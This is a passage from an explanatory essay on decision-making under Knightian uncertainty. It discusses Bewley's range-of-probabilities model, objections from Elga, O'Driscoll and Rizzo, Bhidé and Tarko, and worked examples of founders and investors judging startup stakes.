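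A range also shows whether the uncertainty affects the decision. If insurance is worth buying whenever John's risk exceeds 20 per cent, all five calculators lead to the same choice. If it is worth buying only above 40 per cent, he has to decide which calculators to trust.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule for such cases in 1986. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002) drops the assumption that a person can compare any two options. She prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value for every probability in her range. If neither option does, she can't compare them. Bewley also assumes *inertia*, meaning that she keeps to her existing plans unless she prefers the alternative.

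Suppose Tess, the retired teacher, puts the chance that Lena's company will succeed between 5 and 25 per cent. A stake that would be worth $1.2 million if it succeeds is then worth between $60,000 and $300,000 on average. She won't buy the stake for $200,000, and if she already owned it, she wouldn't sell it for that price either. Bewley thought this matched Knight's idea that investors avoid new opportunities they find hard to evaluate.

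He also wanted to explain why people so rarely bet with each other. If two Bayesians with the same aims and information make different decisions, they must have different probabilities, and there should be odds at which both would bet. But outside casinos and racetracks, people often disagree without betting. On Bewley's theory, two people bet only if the lowest probability that one of them gives an event is higher than the other's highest. Bewley doubted the simpler explanation, that each suspects the other of knowing more, because people usually seem very fond of their own decisions.

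In Ellsberg's urn, Bewley's rule allows the usual choices but doesn't predict them. B's expected value could be anywhere from $0 to $67, and A's is $33, so the rule doesn't rank them, and a person offered a swap would keep whichever she had. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed choosing the option whose worst expected value is highest, which gives A and D. Their rule is extremely cautious, though. If the urn held just one red ball, and all the others were black or yellow in an unknown proportion, a person following it who considered every possible proportion would still bet on red instead of black.

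The philosopher Adam Elga raised a strong objection to ranges in 2010. Suppose someone's probability that Mira's company will last five years runs from 10 to 80 per cent. One bet loses $10 if it lasts and pays $15 if it doesn't. Another pays $15 if it lasts and loses $10 if it doesn't. Each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in the range, so a person who follows Bewley's rule and is offered them one at a time may refuse both, even though accepting both would guarantee a $5 gain. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one.

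Bewley's theory allows an answer. If she knows that both bets are coming, she can plan to accept both, since a certain $5 is better than nothing for every probability in the range. She can miss out on the $5 only if the second bet is a surprise. Also, Bewley claimed only that inertia is compatible with rationality, not that rationality requires it. But his theory doesn't determine which of two incomparable options she will or should choose if she has to give up her existing plans.

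### Bayesian founders with ranges

Gans defends the Bayesian theory of entrepreneurship against Knight using Bewley's model, which does not require precise probabilities. In that model, the theory's predictions about experiments, venture financing and strategic choice still hold, although founders face harder decisions.

A test can be useful to Tess even though she has no precise prior. When Lena wins the pilot, Tess can triple the odds at both ends of her range, which moves it from 5–25 per cent to 14–50 per cent. She still refuses, because the lower end is below her break-even point of 16.7 per cent, though a Bayesian who started at 10 per cent would now invest. After a second, independent result of the same strength, Tess's range is 32–75 per cent, and she invests too. Using a range makes her slower to invest, but she still has a reason to pay for tests and wait for their results.

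This doesn't fully answer Knight, because Bewley's model assumes that Tess has a complete list of what might happen and is unsure only of the probabilities.

### Outcomes nobody has listed

The Austrian-school economists Gerald O'Driscoll and Mario Rizzo made a harder objection in 1985. They wrote that genuine uncertainty involves "the inherent unlistability of all possible outcomes", in a passage that José Luis Ricón reprints in Nintil's *Jousting with the Knightian knights*. They added that the market itself keeps producing the changes that people must adapt to.

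Tiny Speck, founded in 2009 to make an online game, is a good example. The game failed and closed in 2012. The company then turned its internal chat software into Slack, which Salesforce bought in 2021 for about $28 billion. A careful investor in 2009 could have given probabilities to the game being a hit, a modest success or a failure, but she wouldn't have thought to include office messaging among the outcomes.

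The business scholar Amar Bhidé also defends Knight, but his objection is different. In *Uncertainty and Enterprise*, Bhidé (2025) concentrates on information that people know they lack, rather than on possibilities that nobody has thought of. He argues that human affairs change too much for numerical estimates to be useful, and that a "50:50 chance" is usually just a way of expressing confidence. For a single case, he thinks varied evidence is more persuasive than many observations of the same kind. In a murder investigation, a few fingerprints together with the suspect's DNA may be worth more than dozens of his fingerprints.

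Bayes's theorem gives the same result for the fingerprints. Once one print shows that the suspect was in the room, the next is about as probable if he is innocent as if he is guilty, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Bhidé is also right that few founders calculate probabilities. But when Lena asks for money, Tess has to judge whether the company's probability of success is above or below her break-even point, even if she doesn't need an exact figure. Superforecasters' records also show that numerical probabilities can be useful for single events, though mostly over months or a few years, not the twenty years of Keynes's examples.

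Vlad Tarko, an economist sympathetic to the Austrian school, tried to answer O'Driscoll and Rizzo in *Can Probability Theory Deal with Entrepreneurship?* (2013). He accepts Jaynes's view that every probability depends on background information. In the passages that Nintil reprints, he redefines risk as the probability of an event given one set of assumptions, and uncertainty as the possibility that those assumptions are wrong. If X₁, X₂ and so on are rival sets of assumptions, and B is the background knowledge used to judge them, then

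P(event | B) = Σ P(event | Xᵢ and B) × P(Xᵢ | B).

For example, Mira might give her company a 30 per cent chance of success if cafés want cheaper heating and 5 per cent if they only want to look green. If she thinks the two explanations are equally probable, her overall chance is 17.5 per cent. Tarko concedes that this doesn't remove all uncertainty, because B might also be wrong.

He has two replies to the problem of outcomes that can't be listed. The first is that a theory of entrepreneurship should describe people, and people consider only a few possibilities at a time, so the list can be short as long as it can change. Founders differ partly because they have different lists. The second uses a device from Larry Bretthorst, a student of Jaynes, who added one more hypothesis, "something else not yet thought of". Giving it some probability doesn't change the relative probabilities of the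 listed hypotheses. Tarko concludes that a rational person would make the same decision with or without it.

This conclusion is wrong for the decision founders and investors most often face. Suppose an investor gives Mira's company a 20 per cent chance of making a $200,000 stake worth $1.2 million and an 80 per cent chance of making it worthless. The stake is worth $240,000 on average, so the investor should buy it rather than leave the money in the bank. If she now reserves 25 per cent for something else, the chance of success falls to 15 per cent and the chance of failure to 60, and the listed outcomes contribute only $180,000 to the average. The money in the bank is still worth $200,000, so whether she should invest depends on whether the stake would be worth more than $80,000 on average if something else happened. Nobody can calculate that without a description of the other outcomes.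 Tarko's claim is safe only when the unlisted outcomes would affect all her options equally, as they might if she were choosing between two versions of the same machine.

Bayes's theorem can't update the extra hypothesis either, because "something else" doesn't give the evidence any particular probability. The investor can only notice that every hypothesis on her list is predicting badly, as Jaynes did with Wolf's die, and then look for a better list. Tarko quotes Steve Gull's advice to choose possibilities that make useful predictions and revise them when the predictions fail, and thinks founders work the same way. This reasonably describes how Tiny Speck found its second product, but no rule of probability led its founders to look at their own chat software.

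The investor can still limit her expected loss. A shareholder can lose no more than her stake, so the outcome "something else" can't be worth less than nothing to her. If 25 per cent is a fair probability for that outcome, she loses at most $20,000 on average by investing. She can't set a similar limit on what she might gain.
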